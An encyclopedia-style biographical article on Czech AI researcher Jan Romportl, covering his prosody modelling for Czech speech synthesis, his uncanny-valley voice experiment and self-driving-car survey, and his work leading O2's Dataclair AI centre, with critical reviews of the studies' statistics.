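# Jan Romportl: from speech research in Pilsen to industry data science and the Czech AI debate

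## Who is Jan Romportl, and what did he do in speech research?

Jan Romportl is a Czech specialist in artificial intelligence who started out as a speech researcher at the University of West Bohemia in Pilsen. From the early 2000s he worked there on software that reads Czech aloud, and he later headed the university's department of human-machine interaction. He also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He then spent seven years at the telecom operator O2 Czech Republic, where he built up its forty-person AI centre, Dataclair. He co-founded Elin.ai, a startup whose app helps teenagers handle difficult situations online, and has advised firms including Livesport and Deloitte. In February 2025 he was working at the Department of Philosophy in Pilsen, and he has since become AI and Data Director of the software company Trask. Most of this outline comes from Brejlová's *Jan Romportl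 vede AI ve firmě...*, a news item on the Czech site Lupa.cz that doesn't date these posts. The philosophy post comes from Dobrovolná's *We'll never know if AI has consciousness, says Jan Romportl* (2025), on the university's news pages.

### Studies

In a magazine report on a panel discussion from 2019, the University of West Bohemia (ZČU) introduced Romportl as a cybernetics graduate of its Faculty of Applied Sciences who had also studied philosophy of science at doctoral level at its Faculty of Arts. The magazine doesn't give his academic titles (Ing., Mgr. or Ph.D.), graduation years or thesis subject, and its wording doesn't make clear whether his philosophy studies led to a degree.

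By October 2002, Romportl was publishing on speech melody with two Pilsen colleagues, Jindřich Matoušek and Daniel Tihelka. Their earliest paper on the subject is *Prosody Model and its Application to Czech TTS System* (2002). The same three wrote *Advanced Prosody Modelling* (2004), which Romportl signed with a student e-mail address. He was probably still enrolled then, although he used a departmental address on other papers that year. In 2004 he also wrote a Czech text on generating prosody for speech synthesis. He later cited it with the university's name but didn't say what kind of work it was, so it could be a thesis.

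At the 2019 panel, he said he had always been interested in the point where the engineering of AI ends and the connection with people begins. This fits his time in Pilsen, where, according to ZČU, he taught the history of cybernetics and philosophical questions about AI alongside his research on speech technology.

### How a machine read Czech aloud in the 2000s

Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into spoken sound. ARTIC was the Czech TTS system from Pilsen's Department of Cybernetics. *Recent Improvements on ARTIC* (2004), by Matoušek, Romportl and colleagues, describes how it worked.

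The program first spelled out digits and abbreviations as words and used punctuation to find the clauses. It then converted spelling into sounds. Czech spelling is regular enough to do this mostly by rules, with a dictionary for the exceptions. In his lecture slides, Matousek (2025) gives the example of *zpěv* ("singing"), which Czechs pronounce [spjef] because *z* loses its voicing before *p* and *v* loses its voicing at the end of the word. ARTIC's early versions distorted words that begin with a vowel because the designers had left out the glottal stop, the catch in the throat that Czech speakers put before the vowel. After they added a rule for it, 99% of the preferences in an informal test with 17 listeners went to the new version.

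Prosody came next. It is the melody, loudness, timing and phrasing of speech, as distinct from the individual sounds. Melody depends on fundamental frequency (F0), the rate at which the vocal cords vibrate, which listeners hear as pitch. A TTS system needs prosody because pitch can change what a sentence means. In Czech, "Přijde zítra" means "he is coming tomorrow" if the pitch falls on *zítra*, and "is he coming tomorrow?" if it rises there. The words and their order stay the same because a Czech yes/no question needs neither an auxiliary verb nor inversion. If a voice spoke both sentences on a single note, a listener couldn't tell them apart, however clear the voice was. The first version of ARTIC spoke on a single note because its designers had put intelligibility first and generated no prosody.

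Finally, the program built the sound from pieces of recorded speech. In ARTIC these were triphones, single speech sounds classified by the sounds on either side of them. The simpler version stored one recording of each triphone and altered its pitch and length to fit the sentence. This damaged the sound, and Matoušek and colleagues admitted that the result was slightly buzzing. To fix this, they were trying unit selection, which builds sentences from a large database with many candidate recordings for each short piece. The program penalizes candidates for differing from the wanted pitch and duration and for joining their neighbours badly. It looks for the sequence with the lowest total penalty, so the recordings need less alteration.

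### Romportl's prosody model

Romportl worked mainly on prosody in this team effort. ARTIC had two ways of producing it. The older one used 21 hand-set parameters and 14 "cadences", pitch patterns each the length of one prosodic word (a group of words under a single stress). Every prosodic word in a clause got a flat cadence except the last, which rose or fell depending on the type of sentence. This method could distinguish the two readings of "Přijde zítra", but it sounded mechanical.

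The newer model took its patterns from recordings. Romportl described it most fully in *Structural Data-Driven Prosody Model for TTS Synthesis* (2006), which he wrote alone. He used a corpus of 5,000 sentences containing 55,655 prosodic words, each with its own F0 curve. An algorithm rescaled every curve to multiples of its starting pitch and grouped similar curves, and the average curve of each group became a cadence. Romportl tried inventories of 3 to 200 cadences and got good results with 30.

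To choose among them, the model needs to know what each word is doing in the sentence. A grammar divides the sentence into clauses, phrases and finally "prosodemes", abstract units that stand for a communicative function such as a finished statement or a yes/no question. Each prosodic word then gets a description of eight values:

- the number of clauses in the sentence, and which of them the word is in
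- the type and length of its prosodeme, and the word's place within it
- its number of syllables, its number of sounds and the position of its stressed vowel

The two readings of *zítra* differ in just one of these values, the type of prosodeme.

For each description the model looks up a starting pitch and a set of cadences that occurred with that description in the corpus. It then picks the combination that joins most smoothly. Let $i_j$ be the starting pitch of word $j$, $a_j$ the average of the first two points of its cadence, and $b_j$ the average of the last two. For a sentence of $p$ words, the model minimises

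$$J=\sum_{j=2}^{p}\left(a_j\, i_j-b_{j-1}\, i_{j-1}\right)^2$$

which adds up the squared jumps in pitch between neighbouring words. With invented numbers: if *přijde* starts at 200 Hz and its cadence ends at 0.9 times that, the word ends on 180 Hz. A cadence for *zítra* that begins at 190 Hz leaves a jump of 10 Hz and adds 100 to $J$. The program draws the first cadence at random, to imitate the variation in real speech, and fits the others to it.

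The model's weakness was that no corpus contains every possible description. Romportl's theoretical solution was based on "prosodic homonymy", in which speakers use the same melody for two descriptions, so the model can substitute one for the other. He had no finished method for finding such pairs, so ARTIC changed the least important values of an unknown description until it matched a known one.

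A year later, Romportl and Kala (2007) added loudness and timing to the account in *Prosody Modelling in Czech Text-to-Speech Synthesis*. Their single rule for intensity was to multiply the amplitude of stressed syllables by 1.3. This raises the level by about 2.3 decibels, within the range of 1 to 3 decibels that they cite from Czech phonetics.

To predict durations, they used decision trees, which ask a series of questions about a sound's neighbours and its position. They trained one tree per phoneme (distinct speech sound) on more than 400,000 examples with 172 features each. The typical error fell from 24.47, when every phoneme got its average length, to 18.89, and the correlation with real durations rose from 0.85 to 0.92. The size of this gain calls for caution, because they achieved it only after discarding examples with improbable durations. With all examples kept, the error was 22.56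 and the correlation was 0.75, lower than with the plain averages. They didn't run a formal listening test, but informally judged that the new durations sounded the same or better.

The duration work was joint and may have been more Jiří Kala's than Romportl's, since Kala and Matoušek also published it without Romportl in *Duration Modelling in Czech TTS System using Classification and Regression Trees* (2007).

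### What listeners thought

In September 2004, Romportl, Tihelka and Matoušek reported the main test of the melody model in *Naturalness of Prosody Models*. It consisted of two experiments with the same 16 listeners, most of them university students and staff.

In one experiment, the listeners heard ten sentences with rule-based and data-driven prosody, once in a female voice and once in a male voice, and picked the version that sounded more human. They clearly preferred the data-driven version. Matoušek and colleagues, evidently reporting the same comparison, put its share at 64% for the female voice and 74% for the male. The male result is odd, since the model had learned its melodies from a woman. Romportl and colleagues suspected that a lower voice suffers less when software shifts its pitch. They also noticed that lay listeners tended to prefer the machine-like version if the livelier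 one contained even one mistake, while people who worked on TTS forgave such mistakes.

The other experiment compared four ways of generating F0: a monotone, the rules, the data-driven model, and the real speaker's melody transplanted onto the synthetic voice. Listeners graded twelve sentences, three per method, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), in the female voice only. The real melody averaged almost 2. The data-driven model was "not much worse" and considerably better than the rules. The other three averages appear only in a chart, without exact figures. In his 2006 paper, Romportl described what looks like the same test with the scale reversed, so that the real melody scored 4 out of 5. He added that the monotone had the worst average, although some listeners also gave it a 4.

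Real human melody scored a full mark below the maximum, which suggested to the team that listeners could not separate the melody from the artificial sound of the voice. The comparison is also limited because each method was tested on a different set of only three sentences, so some of the difference between methods may come from the sentences. The paper contains no significance test. The first experiment is better evidence because both models were tested on the same text.

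Romportl ran two smaller tests with 14 listeners each. In the first, listeners compared a version that chose among several cadences per word with an earlier version that used a single fixed cadence. They preferred the newer version in 60% of cases and heard no difference in 20%. In the second, listeners used a four-point scale to compare synthetic sentences with the original speaker's speech. Most sentences scored between 2 (different from hers but natural) and 3 (recognisably her style).

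By 2007 the bottleneck in ARTIC was dividing sentences into phrases, the step before generating their melody. Romportl and Kala conceded that the system's rules for this were very inaccurate and that it ignored emphasis on particular words. People also disagree about where phrases begin and end, so in *Statistical Evaluation of Prosodic Phrases in the Czech Language* (2008) Romportl used answers from 103 listeners to estimate the most probable boundaries. In a companion paper, *Prosodic Phrases and Semantic Accents in Speech Corpus for Czech TTS Synthesis* (2008), he reported results for phrases and emphasised words in 250 Czech sentences. Marking up a whole corpus by hand was impractical, so in *Automatic Prosodic Phrase Annotation in a Corpus for Speech Synthesis* he tested whether classifiers, including neural networks, could do it instead. In *Cena řetězení v syntéze řeči výběrem jednotek*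 (2012), a Pilsen dissertation on unit selection, Legát thanked him for the online interface that the team used for its listening tests.

### Recording the voices

The quality of a unit-selection voice depends on its recordings, and a good part of Romportl's later speech work went into making them. He worked on the 2008 unit-selection corpus with Matoušek and Tihelka. The abstract on his author page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-technology papers, describes sentences chosen for a balance of sounds and prosody, and a series of automatic checks to keep the recording sessions consistent.

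The Czech Senior Companion was part of COMPANIONS, a project with European Union research funding. Grůber's doctoral thesis on its Czech voice, *Syntéza expresivní řeči s využitím dialogových aktů k popisu expresivity*, describes the setting as an elderly person talking with a computer about personal photographs. A newsreader's tone would be wrong for such conversations. To study them, the researchers used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which people believe they are talking to a machine, but a hidden human is partly or wholly operating it. This produces realistic dialogue before a machine capable of it exists. The 2009 paper covers these sessions and the recording and annotation of expressive speech for the synthetic voice.

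Two later projects had more specific users. A 2015 paper dealt with voice banking for patients who lose their larynx to surgery. They record their speech beforehand so that a TTS system can later speak in something like their own voice. Papers from 2018 and 2019 covered recordings of air traffic control communication, first for training controllers and then more broadly for developing speech recognition and synthesis. The 2018 paper has six authors, with Luboš Šmídl first and Romportl fifth. The publication list *Jan Romportl* on csauthors.net gives titles and venues but no co-authors for the Companion, voice-banking and 2019 papers, so his share in them is unclear. It also includes a 2014 paper on speech synthesis and the uncanny valley, the hypothesis that something almost human causes unease.

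### After neural synthesis

Neural networks that learn to generate speech from large amounts of recorded data have since replaced the older method of joining recorded pieces, in Pilsen and elsewhere. The Department of Cybernetics lists a 2022 paper by Matoušek and Tihelka on Czech neural synthesis, and Matoušek supervised Vít's 2023 dissertation on the same subject, *Generování české řeči pomocí neuronových sítí*. Julião, Abad and Moniz write in *Evaluating the Prosodic Diversity of TTS Models for L2 Prosody Assessment* that listeners often cannot tell a single synthetic utterance from a natural one.

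Prosody is still a weak point of synthetic speech. *Toward Objective and Interpretable Prosody Evaluation in Text-to-Speech* (2025) identifies prosodic weaknesses in particular neural models that average listener scores, like those the Pilsen team collected in 2004, do not reveal. A master's thesis on Czech, *Prozodické frázování a melodická kontura otázek v českých Text-to-Speech syntézách*, defended at Charles University in Prague on 11 February 2026, compares the phrasing and question melodies of neural voices with those of people reading aloud. Phrase breaks in the neural voices followed punctuation more closely, and their question melodies differed from the human ones. Listeners reliably recognised the synthetic speech and rated it less natural, especially where its prosody differed from that of the human readers.

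## What did he study in the philosophy and ethics of AI?

While the Pilsen team worked on making synthetic voices sound human, Romportl began to ask whether people wanted that from a machine. The question came out of the Companion project, which he describes in *Speech Synthesis and Uncanny Valley* (2014). The team recorded 60 hours of conversations between elderly people and an on-screen character with a rather artificial voice. He recalls that the team didn't expect the seniors to enjoy the conversations much, but they enjoyed them greatly and often became emotional. Romportl wondered whether the robotic voice helped, since it suited a partner that was obviously a machine.

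He had some training for such questions. In 2014 he supervised a philosophy thesis, Tisarová's *Hypotéza „uncanny valley“ ve vztahu k syntetické řeči*, and its title page lists his titles as Ing., Mgr. and Ph.D. In Czech usage these normally mean a master's degree in engineering, another master's outside it, and a doctorate, though they don't specify the subjects.

Romportl also drew on his experience of teaching at several faculties, where students reacted differently to the term "artificial intelligence". He writes that young engineers accept a one-line definition and move on to neural networks, while philosophy students analyse the word "artificial" until they conclude that it means nothing.

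In the mid-2010s he was affiliated with two departments at the university: the Department of Cybernetics, and the Department of Interdisciplinary Activities at the New Technologies Research Centre. His later paper on self-driving cars lists him in the centre's Man-Machine Interaction Department, evidently the department he headed. It isn't clear when he took over, or whether one of the centre's two departments grew out of the other. By June 2018 he described himself as chief data scientist of O2, but a 2022 conference on the philosophy of AI still listed him as a speaker from the University of West Bohemia.

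### The Beyond AI conferences

From 2011 to 2013 the university held a yearly conference called Beyond AI. It invited engineers, natural scientists and humanities scholars, and especially sought work that tended to be received badly at mainstream AI conferences. Romportl chaired the opening keynote session in 2011 and the keynotes in 2012, and edited the resulting books with colleagues.

The first programme, Beyond AI's *Interdisciplinary Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* (2011), ranged from robot control and HIV treatment to the moral agency of machines. It also included a talk on voice banking by two Pilsen speech researchers. The second conference, *Artificial Dreams*, took place in November 2012. According to Beyond AI's *Keynotes BAI 2012*, its speakers included the Oxford ethicist Julian Savulescu, who spoke on what kind of morality AI should have, and Kevin Warwick of the University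 of Reading, who had experimented with implants in his own nervous system. The third, Beyond AI's *Artificial Golem Intelligence* (2013), addressed why the field treats artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, as its holy grail.

Springer published two volumes from the first two conferences. Kelemen, Romportl and Zackova edited *Beyond Artificial Intelligence: Contemplations, Expectations, Applications*, and Romportl, Zackova and Kelemen (2015) edited its 16-chapter successor, *Beyond Artificial Intelligence: The Disappearing Human-Machine Divide*.

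The best-known paper in the second volume is probably Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's on forecasts of human-level AI, which had already appeared in the conference proceedings as Armstrong and Sotala (2012), *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. From a database of 257 predictions going back to the 1950s, they took the 95 that gave a timeline and reduced each to a single date. The dates often differed by fifty years, and the most common forecast put AI 15 to 25 years away. They also concluded, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a spreadsheet column on how each prediction was reached, thinking it recorded who was an expert. This had put Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, among others, in both groups. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 27% of predictions by AI researchers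 fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 54% of those by researchers working specifically on AGI. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title as Grace's, accepted the correction but stood by the broader conclusion that experts are poor at predicting AI, because their forecasts conflict and many have already failed.

Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre concerned with humanity's long-term prospects. So did Anders Sandberg, a keynote speaker in Pilsen in 2011 and 2013. Romportl therefore had contact with the institute's researchers from 2011 at the latest. Brejlová writes in a news item on Lupa.cz that Romportl worked there himself, but she gives neither a post nor dates, and his papers from these years list only Pilsen addresses. His role there is undocumented, and he may have been an employee, a visitor or something less formal.

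Romportl shared the institute's interest in dangers that people create for themselves. In an undated Czech text, he complained about "tired" grant-hunting at universities and suggested they spend their time on good education and saving humanity instead.

### When does a machine become natural?

Romportl's own chapter in the 2015 volume, "Naturalness of Artificial Intelligence", is a short position paper. In it, he asks what separates artificial things from natural ones, and whether an AI could ever become natural. He concedes that the world may contain no such division, but people still need one to talk about the difference between a plastic bag and a bracket fungus.

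Romportl bases his distinction between natural and artificial on two Greek words, *physis* (nature, or whatever grows by itself) and *logos* (speech and reason). Language moves people from *physis* towards *logos*. The more someone says about a plant's root, the more abstract the description becomes, and it never fully captures the root. He therefore defines something as natural to the extent that it "defies being captured by language", and artificial to the extent that language fully determines what it is.

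Most things are partly natural and partly artificial. A white plastic garden table is almost wholly artificial, because its designer's drawings and a description of the manufacturing process contain everything there is to know about it except its scratches and the experience of encountering that particular table. A description of an old wooden table can give its dimensions, its weight and the carpenter's method, but can't capture its grain or smell.

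A description can be complete and still be too long for a person to use. Ten million "words" could describe a root quite well if a computer displayed them as a ten-megapixel photograph, but nobody could learn what the root looks like by reading them one by one. He borrows from the Czech mathematician Petr Vopěnka, whose alternative set theory treats as infinite whatever lies beyond the horizon of what people can survey. People can survey a system of five simple parts but not one of 100 billion interacting parts, even if engineers made every part. Language can no longer capture the whole of the larger system, so by the definition that system has begun to turn natural.

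Romportl applies this to two ways of building AI. In "Good Old-Fashioned AI", programmers write explicit symbols and rules and know what makes the program work. He thinks such a system can only be artificial. In emergent AI, intelligence is supposed to arise from the interaction of a huge number of simple elements, as in a neural network. He compares the engineers of such systems to priests or shamans, because they know what they did but not what makes the result intelligent. He thinks a mind that arose this way would be as natural as a human one.

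The chapter's argument is weakened by its use of "capture" in two senses. With the wooden table, the word means describing a thing exactly, but with the AI engineer, it means understanding why something works. A file of a neural network's numbers describes the network exactly but explains very little. A rule-based program with millions of lines can also be too large for anyone to understand, and then it ought to count as partly natural too. The chapter needs a sharp line between the two kinds of AI, but its definition makes the difference a matter of degree. Romportl's melody model for ARTIC, which combines a hand-written grammar with cadences learned from recordings, would fall somewhere in the middle.

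Another problem with the conclusion is that a network would become less natural if researchers worked out how it functions, even though the network itself hadn't changed. Romportl could accept this, since he says the distinction belongs to how people conceive the world. But then calling a machine's mind natural means only that people are limited in how they can describe it, which doesn't show that the machine has a mind. The chapter also gives no evidence for its closing remark that natural machine intelligence "has already started to emerge".

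His observation about engineers has lasted better. People who train large neural networks do choose a procedure and then have to investigate what came out of it. Three years later, in his slides for the talk *Umělá inteligence v přirozeném světě* ("AI in the natural world"; Romportl, 2018), he applied this observation to a more practical problem. He argued that developers create only a substrate, and that an AGI's values will be among the things that emerge from it. He asked how anyone could make sure those values agree with humanity's, and what humanity's values are. Developers have more influence than this suggests, since they choose the training data and what to reward, but his questions don't depend on his theory of naturalness. In the slides he calls AGI both an existential risk and a hope, an early version of the warnings he gives today.

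### Two voices on Skype

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed the uncanny valley hypothesis, which holds that people's affinity for an artefact grows as it becomes more lifelike, drops sharply just short of full likeness, and then recovers. C-3PO from *Star Wars* is endearing, for example, while a very accurate android can be creepy. Romportl suspected that a very natural voice might have a similar effect if everything else about the speaker was still machine-like.

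Tisarová ran the experiment for her thesis, and Romportl reported it in the 2014 paper. The 30 volunteers, 15 women and 15 men, had an average age of 23.5. Most were students from a technical faculty and a philosophical one. They believed they would test an AI system with two female identities by chatting over Skype about two photographs, one of a bus station and one of a railway station. It was a Wizard-of-Oz set-up in which Tisarová wrote the replies and only the text-to-speech software was real. She imitated the faults people expected of such systems, with awkward pauses, interruptions and a lack of common sense.

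Both voices came from ARTIC. Voice A was an old, simpler one with a single recording of each sound unit, and the volunteers found it very robotic. Voice B used unit selection from more than 10,000 recorded sentences, without altering the sound. Half the volunteers heard A first, and the other half B. The two conversations lasted about seven and eight minutes on average.

Afterwards the volunteers filled in a questionnaire about which voice they liked less and which conversation was less unpleasant. Romportl wanted to know which voice bothered them more, and he feared that people who disliked talking to machines would answer "neither" if asked which they liked *more*.

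Twenty-two people preferred the natural voice, seven preferred the robotic one, and one had no preference. Twenty found the conversation with the natural voice less unpleasant, while six found the one with the robotic voice less unpleasant. Gender, the order of the voices and the length of the conversations made no detectable difference.

The volunteers' field seemed to matter. Of the 12 with a technical background (which included economics), 11 disliked the robotic voice and one disliked the natural voice. Of the 17 from the humanities, ten disliked the robotic voice and seven the natural one. These figures add up to 21 against 8, but the overall count was 22 against 7, and Romportl doesn't explain the discrepancy. His test of the difference between the groups gave p = 0.05, meaning a 5% chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the groups were really alike.

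He offered two explanations. People from the humanities might be more easily drawn into the uncanny valley, or technical people might feel it too but let their enthusiasm for technology override it. In the abstract, he concluded that a positive attitude to new technology can "probably" supersede and invert the effect, but in the body of the paper he more cautiously called the idea a speculative hypothesis.

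A sample of 30 can support the finding that the students had a preference. If people had no real preference, a split as uneven as 22 to 7 would occur about once in 120 experiments, and 21 to 8 about once in 40. Romportl was, if anything, too cautious when he called the overall preference unconvincing. The size of the preference is much less certain, since the true share of such students who dislike the robotic voice could be between about 58% and 88%.

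The evidence for the finding about attitudes is much weaker. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better, gives a p-value of about 0.09 on the same figures. If one more technical volunteer had disliked the natural voice, Romportl's own test would have given 0.16. He also ran eleven such tests, so one borderline result is unsurprising. And nobody measured the volunteers' attitude to technology, only their field of study or work.

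A more basic problem is that the experiment found no uncanny valley to invert. Most of the humanities group preferred the natural voice too. The experiment also used only two voices, which is too few to show a curve that rises, falls and rises again. A valley might still exist between Voice B and a real human voice, or appear only with listeners who are less used to computers. Romportl wanted to repeat the study with more people, especially from outside universities.

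Later work has mostly gone against the hypothesis. In *The Human Takes It All*, researchers at the University of Potsdam had 95 adults rate short clips of two synthetic voices and one human voice between September 2018 and February 2019. The researchers had predicted an uncanny valley, but the more human a voice and its speaker seemed, the less eerie people found the speaker. Listeners' attitudes to robots played almost no role, which also counts against Romportl's explanation. The paper cites a 2018 study in which Baird and colleagues found that the likability of 13 German male voices rose steadily with human-likeness.

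Neither study quite repeats his test, though. The Potsdam clips lasted under six seconds on average, whereas he worried about a natural voice clashing with clumsy behaviour over a whole conversation. An investment game by Torre and colleagues, also described in the Potsdam paper, comes closer to testing that clash. Players trusted a robot with a synthetic voice more when it behaved generously, and one with a human voice more when it behaved meanly. So the effect of a voice can depend on how the robot behaves, but less neatly than the uncanny valley predicts.

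### Who should die in a self-driving car crash?

After his work on how machines sound, Romportl studied how they should act with Eva Zackova, his co-editor on the Springer volumes. In *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption*, Zackova and Romportl (2018) surveyed Czechs online between June 2015 and April 2016. They wanted to know whether the wording of a moral question changes the answer, because governments might one day consult the public on how cars should behave in unavoidable accidents.

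In their scenario, a self-driving car on a narrow mountain road is about to enter a tunnel when a pedestrian slips and falls in front of it. The car can run over the pedestrian or hit the wall and kill its occupant. Each respondent got one of two versions at random. In the passenger's version, "you" are sitting in the car. In the voter's version, you are voting in a plebiscite on what all such cars should do.

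The survey had 430 respondents, but the main comparison uses the 363 who also finished two personality tests. These are the shares who would sacrifice the person in the car:

| | Passenger's version | Voter's version |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 35% of 69 | 18% of 83 |
| Men | 21% of 107 | 22% of 104 |
| All | 27% of 176 | 20% of 187 |

Large majorities chose to kill the pedestrian either way. People were slightly more willing to sacrifice themselves than to vote for sacrificing someone else, which surprised Zackova and Romportl, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The data are consistent with no effect of wording, but also with a gap of up to about 15 percentage points.

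They nevertheless call the voter's version "less biased" and recommend it for public consultations. "Less biased" here refers to how much the choice varied with who was answering, rather than to the average answer. In the passenger's version, women chose to die more often than men (p = 0.057), and people who scored higher on cooperativeness chose to die more often than those who scored lower. People who scored higher on persistence or conscientiousness more often let the pedestrian die. In the voter's version, neither gender nor any personality trait was associated with the choice.

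But finding a significant association in one group and not in another doesn't show that the association differs between them. That takes a direct comparison, which the paper doesn't report. The published counts allow one for gender, and the result is p = 0.07, which is suggestive at best. The personality findings are weaker still, because the two tests cover a dozen traits in total and a few will look significant by chance. Zackova and Romportl acknowledge this risk for conscientiousness.

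They also expected that a larger survey with as many women as men would reveal a real difference between the versions. A larger sample might reveal one, but balancing the sexes would have little effect. By their figures, it would lower the share of pedestrians killed in the passenger's version from 73% to 72%.

The word "bias" itself implies that a person's character ought not to affect the answer. But someone who would rather die than kill a stranger has made a moral choice, and it is hard to see why a method that hides such choices is more neutral. Such a method may also predict behaviour less well. Zackova and Romportl cite a 2016 study by Bonnefon and colleagues, whose respondents approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers but preferred not to ride in them. A consultation that asked people only as voters would miss that conflict.

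Contrary to other expectations, drivers chose much as non-drivers did, and education made no difference. Answers to the trolley problem (whether to let a runaway train kill five people or divert it to kill one) also did not predict what people wanted from the car. However, those who found the trolley decision hard tended to find the car decision hard too.

The sample's median age was 25, and 49% of those who finished the survey had a degree, about twice the national share. Many came from western Bohemia, where the university could advertise the survey most easily, partly through e-mails to its own students and staff. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the two versions fair within this group, but the percentages are weak evidence of what the Czech public would choose.

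## What did he do in industry, from O2 to Trask?

Romportl was also working for O2 Czech Republic, one of the country's three mobile network operators, when he and Zackova published their car survey in 2018. Brejlová says he spent seven years there but gives no dates. He had joined by October 2017, when he spoke for the company at a conference in Pilsen. In June 2021, O2's parent group, PPF, quoted him as director of Dataclair, O2's AI centre, in *Personal data protection and the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021). He seems most likely to have started in 2016 or 2017, because his papers from the mid-2010s list only Pilsen addresses. If he stayed seven years without a break, he would have left in 2023 or 2024, around the time he started Elin.ai.

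His first known post at O2 was chief data scientist, the title he used in June 2018. An undated biography from the data-software company Teradata says he helped build the data science team and was chief science officer in unnamed startups. The team built on earlier work at O2. Jindřich Fremuth, then O2's chief executive, said in an interview republished by PPF (2024) that the company had set up its analytics department more than a decade earlier and later strengthened it with Dataclair.

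*Do tří let očekávám velké otřesy na trhu práce* (2026), an interview in the Czech business daily e15, credits Romportl with founding and leading Dataclair. The centre opened in 2019, so he probably changed jobs that year.

He seems to have stayed involved with the university during these years, since his publications from 2018 and 2022 list Pilsen affiliations. How he divided his time is unknown. A paper can carry an old address, so he may have worked in both places for less time than the publications suggest.

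### How an operator predicts what customers will do

In *Data Science a umělá inteligence v O2*, the abstract of his Pilsen talk, Romportl (2017) listed the data his team worked with, including mobile network signalling (the messages that phones and masts exchange to manage connections), web traffic, locations, internet television, customer behaviour and several kinds of text. The team used deep learning (neural networks with many layers) for some tasks but had to use linear models that people could easily interpret for others. He also promised the academics in the audience some language processing, the field he came from.

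A common task for such a team is predicting churn, the loss of customers who cancel or move to a competitor. The data scientists take records of past customers, some of whom left, and fit a model that estimates how likely each current customer is to leave. There is no public description of a churn model built under Romportl, so the numbers in this example are invented. Let $c$ be 1 if a customer's contract ends within two months and 0 otherwise, and let $k$ be the number of complaints the customer made in the last three months. A simple model might be

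$$z=-3+1.2\,c+0.8\,k,\qquad P(\text{leaves})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A customer with a long contract and no complaints has $z=-3$, which gives a 5% chance of leaving. A customer whose contract is about to end and who has complained twice has $z=-0.2$, which gives 45%. The company would call the second customer first. An employee can also see why the score is high, because each complaint adds 0.8 to $z$ and the expiring contract adds 1.2. A neural network might predict better, but an employee couldn't read the reasons from its thousands or millions of numbers in this way.

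The gain comes from ranking customers. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Customer Churn Prediction in Telecommunications* (2026) gives the example of a company with 7,043 customers that contacts the 1,408 with the highest scores. About 937 of them are about to leave, which is half of all the leavers. Contacting 1,408 customers at random would reach only about 375 leavers. The example assumes that a quarter of the 937 accept an offer to stay and that each is worth $850 over the next year, which preserves about $199,000 in revenue. This leaves out the cost of the calls and of any discounts, some of which would go to the 471 people who weren't leaving.

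O2 would probably find it harder to match that accuracy, because more than a quarter of the customers in that example leave, whereas Fremuth puts telecom churn at less than 10% a year. If 10% of the 7,043 customers were leaving and the model again put half of them among its top 1,408, only 352 of the calls, or one in four, would reach a customer who was leaving.

A high score also doesn't mean that a call will help. For this reason, *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026), on a similar system for mobile operators, recommends "uplift" analysis. The company leaves a random group of customers alone and compares them with those it contacts. If 20% of the uncontacted customers leave and 17% of the contacted ones do (again, invented numbers), the calls kept three customers in every hundred. Someone with a 45% risk of leaving may have already decided to go, while someone with a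 15% risk might stay for a small discount. In that case, the second person is the better one to call.

Predicting who will want a product works in much the same way, except that the model learns from people who bought it. This is ordinary work at an operator. *Senior Data Scientist*, a job advert from O2's namesake in Slovakia, lists building both kinds of model and estimating how much each customer is worth. Fremuth described how a salesperson in an O2 shop can use such analysis to choose an offer while the customer is there. By 2024 the company could also turn a recorded five-minute call into a table of who the customer is, where they live and which products they use. If a customer mentioned a competitor's service, the software might later suggest that a consultant offer O2's alternative.

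### Dataclair

Dataclair has operated inside O2 since 2019 as an innovation centre for commercial AI, according to PPF. Brejlová put its staff at forty people. Fremuth said the team had more academics and applied researchers than is usual in telecoms, and that it started with machine learning and language models, mainly to support marketing and sales.

The centre also worked for other businesses. PPF lists transport, media, banking and pharmaceuticals among the fields where the group uses AI. Banking is the best described of these. PPF's *Credit risk and fraud models*, an undated product page, offers banks predictions of whether an applicant will be able to repay a loan, based on their history and behaviour in the O2 network. Such predictions could help someone who has never had a loan but has paid their phone bill on time for years. PPF doesn't give the models' accuracy or name the people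 who built them.

In TelcoScore, a similar Czech service, O2 and its two rivals can base such a prediction on a customer's tariff, number of calls and texts, prepaid credit, payments and debts from the previous twelve months, according to Komerční banka's *Statement on Personal Data Protection* (2019). With the customer's consent, the lender receives a single summary of these, which isn't supposed to decide the application by itself. It is unclear whether Dataclair had any part in TelcoScore.

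In its 2021 statement, PPF said that Dataclair's algorithms were fair and that the data they used was "always anonymous". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the credit product, because a bank assessing a particular applicant needs a prediction based on that applicant's records. PPF may have meant that the developers trained the models on anonymous data and used names only when a customer agreed to a check. That would be a reasonable safeguard, but a narrower one than "always anonymous" implies.

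The promise of fairness is hard to assess because PPF didn't define the word or publish any tests. A credit model can treat people with identical phone records the same way and still wrongly reject more people from one group than from another, for instance because people in the first group make fewer calls or prefer prepaid cards. Someone would have to compare the model's errors across groups to find out whether this happened.

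As director, Romportl publicly backed these promises. In the 2021 statement, he called ethical AI "the only possible route down which AI can go" and warned that misuse could be catastrophic. PPF also announced that Dataclair was developing synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones, to eventually replace most personal data. The centre was also starting work with secondary-school students on an app to spot fake news. It's unclear what came of either project.

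His technical contribution is harder to identify than it was in Pilsen, where he published the equations under his own name. The accounts of his time at O2 credit him with founding, building and leading the centre, and don't mention any particular model he designed. This is normal for someone who manages forty people, but it means the products show what his team could do rather than his own engineering.

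The centre has continued without him. O2 Czech Republic's *Senior AI Engineer for Dataclair AI Centre*, a job advert online in September 2026, describes work on "messy" telecom data and on a flagship product for managing the customer lifecycle, from the first contract to the last. The company still promises ethical algorithms that will improve people's lives and make "significant profits at the same time", without explaining what happens when the two aims conflict.

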